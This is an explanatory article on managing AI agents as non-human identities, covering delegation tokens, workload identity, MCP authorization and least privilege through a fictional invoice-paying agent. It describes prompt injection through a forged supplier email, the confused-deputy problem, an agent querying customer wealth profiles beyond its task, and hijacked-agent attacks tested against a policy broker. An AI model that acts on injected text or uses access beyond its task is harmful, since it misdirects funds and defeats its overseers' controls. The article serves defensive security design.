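# AI agents as non-human identities: permissions, boundaries and behaviour under incomplete or manipulated instructions

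## What does it mean to treat an AI agent as a non-human identity?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps with tools to reach a goal. The tools are other programs, such as a mail system, a database or a payment service. To use them, an agent needs an account that they recognise and rules about what that account may do. Security teams use the term non-human identity (NHI) for an account or credential that software or a device uses instead of a person. Such identities have long been in use. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million NHIs in companies, where they outnumbered human identities by 144 to 1.

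Treating an agent as an NHI means grouping it with these accounts and managing it by the same procedures. Specialists disagree about whether that is enough, because the procedures were developed for software that does not choose its own steps.

### An ordinary service account

The simplest kind of NHI is the service account. For example, a shop might run a program every night that copies the day's sales records from its database into a reporting system. An administrator creates an account for the program and issues it a credential, which is a secret or signed proof, such as a key, certificate or token, that an identity uses to authenticate. The program presents this credential when it contacts the database. The database first establishes who or what is making the request (authentication), then checks whether the requester is allowed to perform the requested action (authorization).

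To decide, the database looks up the account's permissions. A permission is a rule that allows a specific operation on a specific resource. This account needs permission only to read the sales table and add rows to the reporting table, so a request to delete a customer fails even if the credential is genuine. The program acts on the authority of a principal, which can be a person, an organisation or another program. Here, the principal is the shop. A principal's authority is everything it is able and allowed to do with its permissions.

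In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) reduces the matter to one question for every service: may this agent perform this action, on behalf of this entity, at this time? Authentication establishes only identity. The rest depends on how well somebody chose the permissions. The usual guide is least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs, for only as long as it needs them. This is easy to apply to the nightly program, because an administrator can read the code, list the calls it makes and grant exactly those.

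### The agent's loop

In a fictional example, a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads an invoice mailbox, reads and edits supplier records, and schedules payments of up to 10,000 euros.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, describe how such an agent works in six steps:

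1. A user or another system may give the agent a request.
2. The agent program sends the language model the available context: the request, standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, and results of earlier calls.
3. The model returns output that helps to select a tool.
4. The program calls the tool.
5. The tool returns a result, which the program can add to the context before it goes back to step 2. The cycle repeats until the model or the program's own logic reaches a stopping condition.
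6. The agent may report back, or ask for more input.

Suppose someone in the fictional company's accounts department asks the invoice agent to pay whatever is due this week. On its first pass, the agent opens the mailbox and finds an invoice for 4,300 euros. On its second, it looks up the supplier and finds that the bank account on the invoice differs from the one on record. The agent could pay the account on record, edit the record and pay the new account, or leave the invoice unpaid and tell a person. No programmer wrote a rule for this case, so the model plans the next step from the text in its context at that moment.

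The account therefore belongs to the program, even though the model chooses what to do. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model have no access to the credentials, so the program holds the key and makes every call. When the payment service authenticates the invoice agent, it confirms that the request came from the right program but gets no information about why the model chose this payment.

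### Which assumptions fail

A team that maintains the nightly copying program assumes, usually without writing it down, that the code doesn't change between releases, the calls are predictable and the purpose stays the same. Ordinary access management relies heavily on these assumptions.

When an account runs fixed code, a reviewer can read the code to find out what the account will do. An agent's readable code is mostly its loop, which may look much the same in an agent that pays invoices and one that answers complaints. The differences in their behaviour come from outside the loop. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels at which people speak of a non-human identity, and the invoice agent has something at each level.

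| Level | What it identifies | How long it lasts | In the fictional invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights and architecture | Until retraining | The language model that the company uses |
| Agent | The configured deployment, with its standing instructions and tools | A session or task | The instructions about invoices, and the mailbox, records and payment tools |
| Workload | One running process | Briefly | The copy of the program running on Tuesday morning |
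| Delegated | Authorization that comes from a person or organisation | As long as the grant | The accounts department's grant to pay suppliers |

In their account, most identity-related weaknesses arise at the agent level. An attacker can insert text into the instructions, steal a credential or abuse a tool without changing the underlying model. A workload-level certificate proves that a trusted process is connecting, but it doesn't show what that process will do next.

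Predictable calls are easy to monitor. If the nightly program queries the payroll at noon, something is wrong. TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents*, an article by Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, describes ordinary NHIs as mostly deterministic, meaning that input X consistently gives output Y. An agent that receives input A may produce any of several outputs. Part of that variation comes from random sampling inside the model, which a developer can reduce. Most of the difficulty would remain, because the invoice agent's input includes mail from strangers, which differs every week. An unusual sequence of calls might be a fault, an attack, or a sensible response to an unusual invoice.

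An administrator can grant permissions once when a program's purpose is stable, as with the nightly program, which will have the same job next year. An agent gets a new job with each request, often in loose language. South contrasts this with ordinary software, where a button click or a completed form leaves a clear record of what the user wanted. An agent may get a scanned invoice with a spoken command, or a long email thread with a line of instruction on top, and must work out both its task and the limits of its authority from that material.

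Spare permissions therefore matter more on an agent's account, because the model may use them on any run. On the nightly program's account, they do harm mainly if someone steals the credential or changes the code.

Much of the older practice is still useful. South points out that an agent calling an outside service is acting as a client application, and that the principles of authentication and authorization apply to it as to any other client. An administrator can revoke its credential, let it expire and log its use.

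### The confused deputy

A permission check can return the correct result and still allow a wrong action. The standard illustration comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). It tells a story that Hardy calls nearly true, with inessential details changed, from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's text into runnable code, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, the engineers gave it a "home files license", which let it write files in its own directory.

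Tymshare's billing file was also in SYSX. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler requested to open the file for writing, the operating system opened it because the compiler had the license for that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The operating system had applied its rule correctly, since the user was allowed to run the compiler and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. Hardy explains that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources. The user lent it authority for the run, and the license gave it authority of its own. The engineers meant it to use the license for statistics and the user's authority for debugging output, but it could not specify which one a given request relied on. The term "confused deputy" still means a program that someone tricks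 into using its own legitimate authority on behalf of a party who lacks it.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmer wrote the code. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy observes that the code was correct when the programmer wrote it and became wrong when the engineers added the license.

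Tymshare then added a system call that let a program specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Hardy had a stake in this remedy because his employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system on capabilities, but his diagnosis of the problem holds even if one rejects the remedy.

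The fictional invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a supplier emails the company, asking it to record a new bank account. The sender has no permission to edit supplier records, but the agent does. If the agent makes the edit, the records system will authenticate the agent, confirm that it has permission and accept the change. Unlike the Tymshare user, who could supply only a file name, the sender can write paragraphs of persuasion, which reach the model in the same context as its instructions. When an attacker plants such text, it is called prompt injection.

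An agent can also misuse a valid permission with no second party involved. Computer Weekly's *When your biggest security risk has never signed a contract*, an opinion article, describes an agent that reconciles accounts, with read access to transaction ledgers and write access to a table of discrepancies. When it meets a complex error, the model infers that data on wealthy customers would help to resolve it, and the agent queries their wealth profiles. Every call is technically legitimate. The article names no organisation, so the case is better read as an illustration than as a documented incident. It also depends on an access management error, since the agent's account must already have been able to reach the wealth profiles. Least privilege would have prevented this misuse, but it would not prevent the invoice agent from paying a real supplier the wrong amount, because paying suppliers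 is its job.

### What the agent could do, and what it tends to do

A security team therefore needs to assess the agent's reach, meaning all the effects it could produce with its present access, whether or not anyone intends them. The team also needs to assess how the agent tends to behave when it meets particular instructions and material. Otsuka and colleagues make a similar division in defining AI identity as a continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do. A credential can verify the declaration but cannot guarantee how the agent will behave.

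The team can work out reach from the permissions, and the answer holds on every run until somebody changes the access or the systems behind it. The fictional invoice agent can edit suppliers' bank details and schedule payments, and together these permissions may let it send the company's money to any bank account. The limit of 10,000 euros may not cap the total loss. If the payment service applies the limit to each payment separately, ten payments of 9,900 euros would all pass, for a total of 99,000 euros.

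Assessing an agent's behaviour requires trials, because a permissions review gives the same result for a careful agent and a reckless one with the same account. A tester might send the invoice agent two hundred invoices with changed bank details and count how often it edits the record without asking anyone. Even if it never does, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to invoices like those in the trial.

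### One more account, a new category, or something like staff

Kasselman and colleagues, who work at identity, security and cloud companies and at OpenAI, make the plainest case for the first of these. They argue that "agents are workloads", meaning running pieces of software, and that existing standards, applied or extended, can establish who an agent is and what it may do. Their draft is a work in progress, but by September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with a successor. In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, one of the draft's authors recounts how it came about and blames an "assembly gap", in which the parts already existed but too many newcomers were reinventing them.

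Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) also takes this side, concluding from survey evidence that AI magnifies existing problems of ownership, visibility and stale credentials rather than introducing an entirely new identity paradigm. When asked what constitutes an AI identity, most respondents chose service accounts, API keys or tokens (the credentials that programs use to call one another), and chatbots. These answers could simply reflect how companies run agents today, which makes them weaker evidence for the conclusion. The survey's sponsor, Oasis Security, sells NHI management.

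The best-known figure for the opposing view comes from an Omdia survey in which, according to TechTarget's article, a slight majority of identity leaders regard agents as a distinct category of identity rather than another type of NHI. Thiemann expects their share to grow. The finding should be treated with caution. *AI Agents and Identity Security* (Thiemann, 2026) reports that the survey was conducted online between 7 and 15 January 2026 with 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals at North American organisations, all involved with or responsible for identity security products. Respondents received cash or an equivalent. BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, commissioned the research, and Omdia's parent company discloses that its analysts have business relationships with technology vendors.

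Neither publication gives a percentage for the "slight majority", and the survey report does not include the question. Even a perfectly random sample of 400 answers would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a result of 52 or 53% would be hard to distinguish from an even split. The survey supports the claim that North American practitioners were fairly evenly divided in early 2026, but it cannot show which side is right.

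Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems built for humans should not be extended to agents, and that designers must start from first principles, because agents are structurally different. Agents have no body or legal personhood, and often no lasting memory. Anyone with the weights can run many copies at once, and the same input can produce different outputs. Otsuka and colleagues still class agents as NHIs, and they rate the workload standards on which Kasselman and colleagues rely as ready for production use in authentication. The two groups disagree on authorization, where Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0, the common standard for granting limited access, can handle one handover of authority but not a chain of them. SailPoint's *Identity Security for AI Agents* (2026), a supplier's page promoting Omdia research, combines both positions by calling agents a new class of non-human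 identities.

Some companies prefer to describe agents as employees. Palo Alto Networks cites a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report on the bank BNY Mellon's first "agentic employee", which tests the security of applications. The comparison is useful because a new employee gets a manager, a defined job and narrow access at first, and an agent would benefit from all three. But employment also relies on the employee being able to answer for mistakes and having something to lose. In ITPro's *Identity security is more important than ever*, the identity company Okta lists lack of accountability, short lifespans and machine credentials among the ways agents differ from human users. Computer Weekly's article proposes a human sponsor, a named person who is accountable for what the agent does.

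### What difference the label makes

In practice, the non-human identity (NHI) label determines which procedures apply to an agent, and at many organisations none do. GuidePoint Security's *Agentic AI Security*, drawing on research by the analyst firm IDC, reports that bots, automation scripts and AI agents are the NHI type that management programmes cover least, with 41.5% of organisations securing them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, fewer than a quarter of organisations had documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities, and more than 16% did not track the creation of new ones. Both surveys have commercial interests behind them, but their findings are consistent.

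Otsuka and colleagues also cite figures that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If the fictional invoice agent shared a key with the company's reporting program, the payment service could not use the key to identify which of them had scheduled a payment, and revoking the key would stop both.

Calling an agent an NHI helps with this. The agent gets its own account, an entry in the inventory, an owner and a credential that expires. The risk is that the company stops there, because ordinary procedures for service accounts don't test how the account's user behaves. Putting agents in a separate category makes room for such tests, and often means buying another product. Omdia asked respondents which types of product would be best for managing agents and let them choose several. Broader data security platforms (56%) and identity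 platforms (49%) drew more support than separate tools for agent identities (39%) or for non-human or machine identities (16%). The staff label is the riskiest guide to access because it encourages a company to lend the agent a clerk's login, with everything the clerk can reach. The records then show the clerk's name beside the agent's actions.

The workload view is right about authentication but leaves out too much else. The fictional company would therefore list the invoice agent in its NHI inventory under its own account and name someone in the accounts department who is responsible for it. It would keep the results of behaviour trials next to the list of permissions, along with the trial date and the versions of the model and instructions tested, since a change to either could make the results out of date even if the account stayed the same.

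## How does an agent prove who it is and for whom it acts?

The fictional invoice agent's own account identifies the program calling the payment service, but not the person who asked for the payment. Suppose Anna, a senior clerk, may schedule payments of up to 25,000 euros, while a trainee may schedule none. Both can type requests to the agent. If the service checks only the agent's account, it handles both requests in the same way, and the trainee can schedule payments through the agent that the service would reject if she submitted them directly.

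### Three arrangements and what each leaves in a log

An agent can use a user's login, act under its own account, or act as itself on behalf of a named user. The table shows what the payment service might record in each case when Anna asks the fictional agent to pay an invoice for 4,300 euros.

| Arrangement | Log entry | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | 10:02, anna, 4,300 euros to supplier 212 | Whether Anna or the agent scheduled the payment |
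| Own account | 10:02, invoice-agent, 4,300 euros to supplier 212 | Who asked for it |
| On behalf of a user | 10:02, invoice-agent for anna, 4,300 euros to supplier 212 | Whether Anna wanted this particular payment |

The easiest method is for the agent to borrow a person's login. The person gives it a password or starts it on a laptop under their own user account. *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that draws on public comments about agent identity, argues against both practices. It objects mainly that shared credentials destroy accountability, because the company can no longer prove which person or program carried out a transaction. Finance and health care require that proof. The problem is harder for consumer services, since a shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may be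 unable to tell the agent from the customer.

An agent's own account suits work that no user requested, such as a nightly check for overdue invoices. It works less well when several people send the agent requests. If Anna requested a payment, an investigator would have to search the agent's own records to trace it to her, and the payment service could not apply her limit when the payment was made.

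In delegation, the third row of the table, Anna gives the agent part of her authority under stated limits, and the records name both of them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an IETF standard, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. A program that impersonates a user is indistinguishable from that user to the service it calls, while a program with delegated authority keeps its own identity and is identified to the service as representing someone else. South recommends that agents use delegation instead of impersonation, but notes that the common protocols assume one user per authorization and that no popular protocol covers an agent shared by several people with different permissions. If the fictional accounts department agreed on a payment in a group chat with the agent, it would be unclear whose limit applied.

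### Workload identity

Delegation works only if the service can recognise the agent, so the agent first needs an identity it can prove. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely deployed set of specifications for naming running programs and giving them credentials. SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIFFE name combines a trust domain, which is the organisation that vouches for the program, with a path within that domain. For the fictional agent, these might be company.example and invoice-agent.

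In the process Kasselman and colleagues describe, each copy of the agent program starts without a password. A provisioning component collects evidence about the program, such as which platform launched it and where it is running, and checks this against the organisation's rules. If the evidence fits, the component issues a short-lived certificate or signed token that ties the agent's name to a cryptographic key. It issues a new one before the old one expires, so nobody has to store a permanent secret in a configuration file.

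The program can then use mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates. On an ordinary web connection, usually only the server does. In large networks, however, a proxy often ends one encrypted connection and opens another, so the payment service would receive the proxy's certificate rather than the agent's. An IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is developing signed proofs that travel with the request itself, so they still reach the service when the request passes through a proxy.

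### From Anna's approval to the payment

Workload identity establishes which program is calling. Anna's authority comes through OAuth 2.0. In the fictional company, the request could go through four steps:

1. The agent program sends Anna's browser to the company's authorization server. She signs in there, so the agent never sees her password, and approves its access to invoices, supplier records and payments.
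2. The authorization server returns a one-time code through the browser. The agent program redeems the code for an access token, proving its own identity with its workload credential.
3. When the agent is ready to pay, the program asks the authorization server to exchange this token for one that works only at the payment service.
4. The program sends the payment request with the new token, and the payment service checks it.

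The exchange in step 3 keeps the broader token away from the payment service. Otherwise, an attacker who found that token in the service's logs could try it on the mailbox and the supplier records too. The program's request contains a subject token, which represents Anna, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The subject token may contain a field named "may_act", which the authorization server can use to check that this agent may act for her.

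The actor token is optional in the standard. Jones and colleagues give an example of a request with only a subject token, and note that this makes delegation impossible. The server would issue a token that identifies Anna but not the agent. A developer who omits one parameter can therefore turn delegation back into impersonation without any error message. Even when the program sends both tokens, the authorization server decides whether the new token names both parties.

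If it does, the contents might look like this, in simplified form:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "anna",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "payments:schedule",
  "exp": "10:05",
  "cnf": "fingerprint of the agent's key"
}
```

The authorization server signs these contents, so any later change makes the signature invalid.

| Field | Meaning | Check at the payment service |
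|---|---|---|
| iss | Issuer of the token | Is it the company's authorization server, and does the signature match its key? |
| sub | Subject, the user whose authority the agent is using | May Anna schedule this payment? |
| act | Actor, the party making the request | May the invoice agent schedule it for her? |
| aud | Audience, the service that may accept the token | Does it name this payment service? |
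| scope | Operations that the token covers | Does it include scheduling a payment? |
| exp | Expiry time | Is it still before 10:05? |
| cnf | Confirmation, which ties the token to a key | Can the caller prove that it holds that key? |

Systems record the agent's name in different places. Kasselman and colleagues put it in the "client_id" field, which identifies the program that obtained the token, while the exchange standard uses "act". *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft that proposes a common format, notes that existing specifications represent delegated actors inconsistently across token types. A payment service that reads the wrong field could miss the agent.

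The sample token also doesn't include the payment amount, so anyone who obtained it and could use it could request a different payment within the limit. One remedy is a transaction token, which Kasselman and colleagues recommend for calls between the small programs that make up a larger service. The payment service would exchange the access token for one that records a transaction number and the amount of 4,300 euros. An attacker who copied that token from a crash report could not use it to pay 9,900 euros.

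### Whose permissions count

With both names in the token, the payment service can apply a rule that uses all the relevant permissions:

**permitted actions = user's rights ∩ agent's grant ∩ organisation's policy**

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so an action must be in all three sets. In the fictional company, Anna may schedule payments of up to 25,000 euros, the agent's grant allows up to 10,000, and company policy forbids payments to a bank account that changed in the past five days. A payment of 4,300 euros to the supplier's old account passes. A payment of 12,000 euros fails because it exceeds the agent's limit, although Anna could make it herself. If the trainee asks the agent to pay 500 euros, the request fails because she has no right to schedule payments. A payment of 4,300 euros to the supplier's new account fails because of the policy.

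*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) builds a framework on this principle. The framework checks every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority delegated to it. The organisation's existing access rules must also allow the action. A company can therefore add agents without rewriting those rules, and the framework cannot give an agent access that they deny.

Without the intersection, the payment service would repeat the mistake of Hardy's compiler, which used its own authority to do something its user had no right to do. Checking the scope field alone doesn't prevent this. As Ibrahim and Li point out, a scope limits what a program may do for a user but does not define what the user may do. The service has to look up Anna's rights separately, and should do so when the request arrives, because a token's contents don't change after it is issued. If Anna moved to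 another department at 10:03, her token would still list the payment scope until 10:05.

When the agent works under its own account, only its grant and the policy limit its access, because there is no user whose permissions also apply. That is a reason to give the nightly check for overdue invoices less access than the agent has when it works for Anna.

### Passing authority along a chain

The fictional invoice agent might delegate some of its work, with one agent extracting figures from scanned invoices and another scheduling payments. Attenuation is the rule that each time an agent passes on authority, it may narrow that authority but never widen it. If A₁ is the set of actions the invoice agent may perform and A₂ is the set it passes to the scheduling agent, then every action in A₂ must also be in A₁ (A₂ ⊆ A₁).

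The token exchange standard can record such a chain by nesting one "act" field inside another. The outermost field names the current actor, and the deeper ones name earlier actors. Jones and colleagues specify that only the top-level fields and the current actor count in access decisions, and that the earlier actors are for information only. A payment service that follows this rule cannot refuse a request on the grounds that an earlier agent is untrusted. The standard also lets the authorization server determine whether the new token has a narrower scope than the old one, so the protection depends on how the company configures that server.

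A macaroon, a type of token that researchers introduced in 2014, enforces narrowing through its construction. As Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, explain, any holder can add a restriction, or caveat, but no holder can widen the token's scope. The mechanism relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short tag from a key and a piece of text. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the tag to the key. In the fictional company, the payment service would hold a secret key K, and the tags would form a chain:

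```
t0 = HMAC(K,  "payment token 88")
t1 = HMAC(t0, "at most 10,000 euros")
t2 = HMAC(t1, "supplier 212 only")
```

The payment service computes t0 and t1 and gives the invoice agent the two lines of text with t1. Before handing the task to the scheduling agent, the invoice agent's program adds the supplier restriction and computes t2. It passes on all three lines of text with t2 but keeps t1 to itself. If the scheduling agent deletes the supplier restriction, the remaining text is valid only with t1, which the agent cannot compute from t2. It can add the line "at most 50,000 euros", but the limit of 10,000 still applies. When the token comes back, the payment service starts from K, recomputes every tag and checks every restriction.

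The invoice agent's program can do all this without contacting the authorization server, which is convenient when it hands out many small tasks. But the server then has no record of the handover unless the company adds one, and anyone who copies a plain macaroon can use it within its restrictions.

### Stolen credentials

Bearer tokens have the same weakness, since they work for whoever presents them. A long-lived API key is worse because it often gives broad access and has no expiry date, whereas a long-lived bearer token may at least limit the scope. NIST's specialists point out that such a key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that has it can call the service. Companies also leave both kinds of credential unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, where an agent or an attacker might find them.

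In a post, NIST's specialists recommend that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it, and that the credentials last no longer than the agent needs them. They acknowledge that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working, but note that many security incidents have begun with stolen or misused keys and that alternatives already exist. The post is advice, not a binding standard. On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) also finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

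Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a token. A year-long key found in yesterday's log may work for months, whereas a five-minute token in the same log has already expired. However, South notes that long tasks can outlast their first access token, so the agent may need a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it uses to get new access tokens. The company then has to protect the refresh token as carefully as any other lasting secret.

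Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) guards against the use of a stolen token before it expires. The agent program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token, in the "cnf" field of the sample above. For each request, the program signs a proof that includes the request's address and type, the time and a unique number. The payment service checks that the key used for the signature matches the fingerprint. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot produce the proof without the private key.

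Binding a token to a key moves the risk to the key. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine may be able to sign valid proofs there. Dantuluri and Sundi confirmed a similar limit in tests of their own system, which tied tokens to workload identities. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload credential. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping private keys in protected hardware where possible, which makes them harder to copy.

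### Connecting to tools through MCP

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside programs and data. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers now download its software kits more than 400 million times a month. That figure includes repeated downloads, so it doesn't show how many agents use the protocol. The protocol's first design had no authentication. The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 revision.

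These rules treat each tool server as a service that accepts OAuth tokens. When an agent program first calls without a token, the server rejects the call and indicates where to find its authorization server. It should also list the scopes the request needs. The program then sends the user through a sign-in and approval much like Anna's. The program must name the tool server the token is for, and that server must check that the token was issued for it.

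A tool server must also reject tokens meant for other services and must not forward the tokens it receives. Suppose the fictional company's supplier-records tool receives Anna's token and needs data from the payment service. If the tool forwarded her token and the payment service accepted it, any tool she used could act for her there. The MCP rules require the tool to obtain a separate token for the payment service. The 2026 revision also requires agent programs to record which authorization server they expect a reply from and to reject a reply that names a different one. This makes it harder for a malicious server to trick the program into handing over an authorization code issued by another server.

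The protocol leaves three weaknesses. First, authorization is optional. Second, tools that run on the same machine as the agent and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the local environment instead, and these can be the kind of stored keys that NIST's specialists warn about. Third, the specified request format uses bearer tokens, so a thief can use a stolen token at the server for which it was issued, although the check on the intended server prevents its use elsewhere.

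Deployed MCP servers appear to be well behind the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. Their study came out before the July revision, so it doesn't show whether the new rules have helped.

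### Which parts are standards

A company can build most of the fictional payment flow today using finished standards, but the parts specific to agents are less settled.

| Component | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, token exchange (RFC 8693) and DPoP (RFC 9449) | Published IETF standards |
| SPIFFE | Published specifications from an open-source project, in wide use |
| MCP authorization | Published specification of the MCP project, optional to implement |
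| OAuth 2.1, on which MCP authorization relies | IETF draft |
| WIMSE credentials and signed proofs | IETF drafts as of July 2026 |
| Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) | IETF working-group draft |
| OAuth actor profile | One person's draft, due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless renewed |

Kasselman and colleagues call their overall model AIMS. It covers an agent's identifier, credentials, permissions and monitoring. The WIMSE working group has adopted their draft, which means it has agreed to work on the text but can still change or abandon it. A supplier that advertises compliance with AIMS is therefore referring to a text that isn't final. The July version was also headed for "informational" status, under which the IETF publishes a document without making it a standard.

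The drafts matter most when one agent calls another or when a request passes between companies. According to South, existing OAuth methods work well within a single company when the agent completes its task while the user is present.

### Testing delegation against a hijacked agent

Dantuluri and Sundi asked how well existing mechanisms work when an attacker completely controls the output of an agent's model. In their view, an agent system is well governed only if such an agent cannot exceed the authority delegated to it, cannot use a stolen credential outside the program it belongs to, and leaves a record of its actions. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that obtains more permissions than its task needs, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access.

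From these they derived eight requirements. Authority must be traceable to a person, must only narrow at each step, and must be tied to the program that received it. Credentials must be short-lived, keys must rotate automatically, and revocation must take effect promptly. A tamper-evident log must cover every privileged action. Finally, something outside the model must decide whether to allow each action. They consider this the most important requirement, because a model that controls access will grant it if hijacked.

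They then read the specifications of nine standards and token types and judged which requirements each could meet. The table gives part of their assessment.

| Standard or token | Traceable to a person | Can only narrow | Tied to its holder | Short-lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| DPoP | No | No | Yes | No |
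| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| MCP authorization | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

No single row meets all four requirements, and none of the nine meets all eight. The individual ratings are less certain. Dantuluri and Sundi present them as their own reading and invite others to check them. Their two sets of ratings for MCP authorization also differ on key rotation, revocation and logging.

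Dantuluri and Sundi examined the default settings of three popular frameworks for building agents. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three met any of the eight requirements by default, so a hijacked agent could call tools unrelated to its task. Developers can add their own controls, and none of these frameworks is presented as an authorization system. An independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other frameworks.

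They propose placing a broker between agents and tools as a policy enforcement point, a program outside the model that checks each requested action and can refuse it. At each handover, the broker issues a new short-lived token with a narrower scope and ties it to the receiving agent's workload identity. They compared the broker with their own runtime in which every agent shared one broad bearer token and the model decided which actions were permissible. All four attacks succeeded against that runtime, but the broker blocked them. It also resisted 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

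To measure the damage a compromised sub-agent could do, Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions with the shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each authorization decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop, far less time than a model needs to respond.

These results are less impressive than they look. The comparison runtime had no access controls outside the model, so it was bound to fail. The average reach of 1.5 reflects how small the simulated tasks were; a company whose tasks each need 300 actions would get a reach of 300. Dantuluri and Sundi partly acknowledge this by presenting the independence from environment size as the real finding. The tests used no live model, and the broker's code is not public. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product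 based on the same principles. The experiment gives good reason to think that the components can work together with little computing overhead, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to define narrow tasks for agents in a real company.

The claim to have blocked the confused deputy also holds only in part, because the broker can stop a hijacked agent only from taking actions that its token doesn't list. If the fictional invoice agent holds a token for scheduling payments to any supplier, and a forged invoice leads it to pay the wrong one, the broker will allow the request because the token covers it.

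### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose the fictional company has built everything above. At 9:58, Anna asks the agent to pay whatever is due this week and approves its access. At 10:00, the authorization server signs the token for the payment service. At 10:02, the model reads an invoice with a new bank account, treats the change as genuine, edits the supplier record and schedules the payment. If company policy has no waiting period for changed accounts, the payment passes every check.

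The signature proves that the company's authorization server issued the token and that nobody has altered it since. The token's contents show that the agent may schedule payments for Anna until 10:05. But the server signed the token two minutes before the model chose where to send the money, so it can't show that Anna wanted that choice.

Signing later would help only partly. A transaction token could include the amount and the bank account, which would prevent anyone from changing them afterwards. But those details would still come from the agent's request. The server has no independent way to check them against what Anna meant by "whatever is due", so it would sign the token even if the account were wrong.

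Somebody has to translate Anna's sentence into specific permissions before the agent asks for a token. Kasselman and colleagues call the task a mission and place this translation outside the scope of their draft. Otsuka and colleagues include checking an agent's intent among five gaps they believe no current technology closes. A company can narrow the gap by asking Anna to confirm the supplier, account and amount before each payment, but she would be doing much of the work she gave the agent.

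The log entry for 10:02 will read "invoice-agent for anna". An investigator can infer that Anna authorised the agent to schedule payments. The investigator will need the invoice and a record of the agent's steps to find out why the agent chose that account.

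## How much access should an agent have, and when should a person approve more?

The fictional invoice agent is told to "pay whatever is due this week", and the permissions it needs depend partly on what is in the mailbox, which it hasn't read when Anna approves its access. Unlike with the nightly copying program, someone has to choose the permissions before anyone knows what steps the agent will take.

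### Why the right permissions depend on the plan

In their research survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when a user grants access. The agent may find a file or switch to another tool only after it sees an intermediate result. Two routes to the same goal can also need different permissions, so nobody can work out the right permissions from the goal alone.

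Developers often grant agents broad access at the start. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the flexibility that makes agents useful. The paper lists five levels at which a company can apply least privilege. The right-hand column shows what each level could mean for the fictional invoice agent.

| Level | Question | Possible limit |
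|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools can the model see? | Mailbox, supplier records and payments, but no payroll |
| Invocation | Does this step need the tool? | No payments while the agent is still matching invoices to suppliers |
| Argument | Which object, recipient or amount? | Supplier 212, 4,300 euros |
| Data | How much of the result does the model receive? | Whether the bank account matches, without the full number |
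| Delegation | What does a sub-agent receive? | The agent that reads scanned invoices cannot schedule payments |

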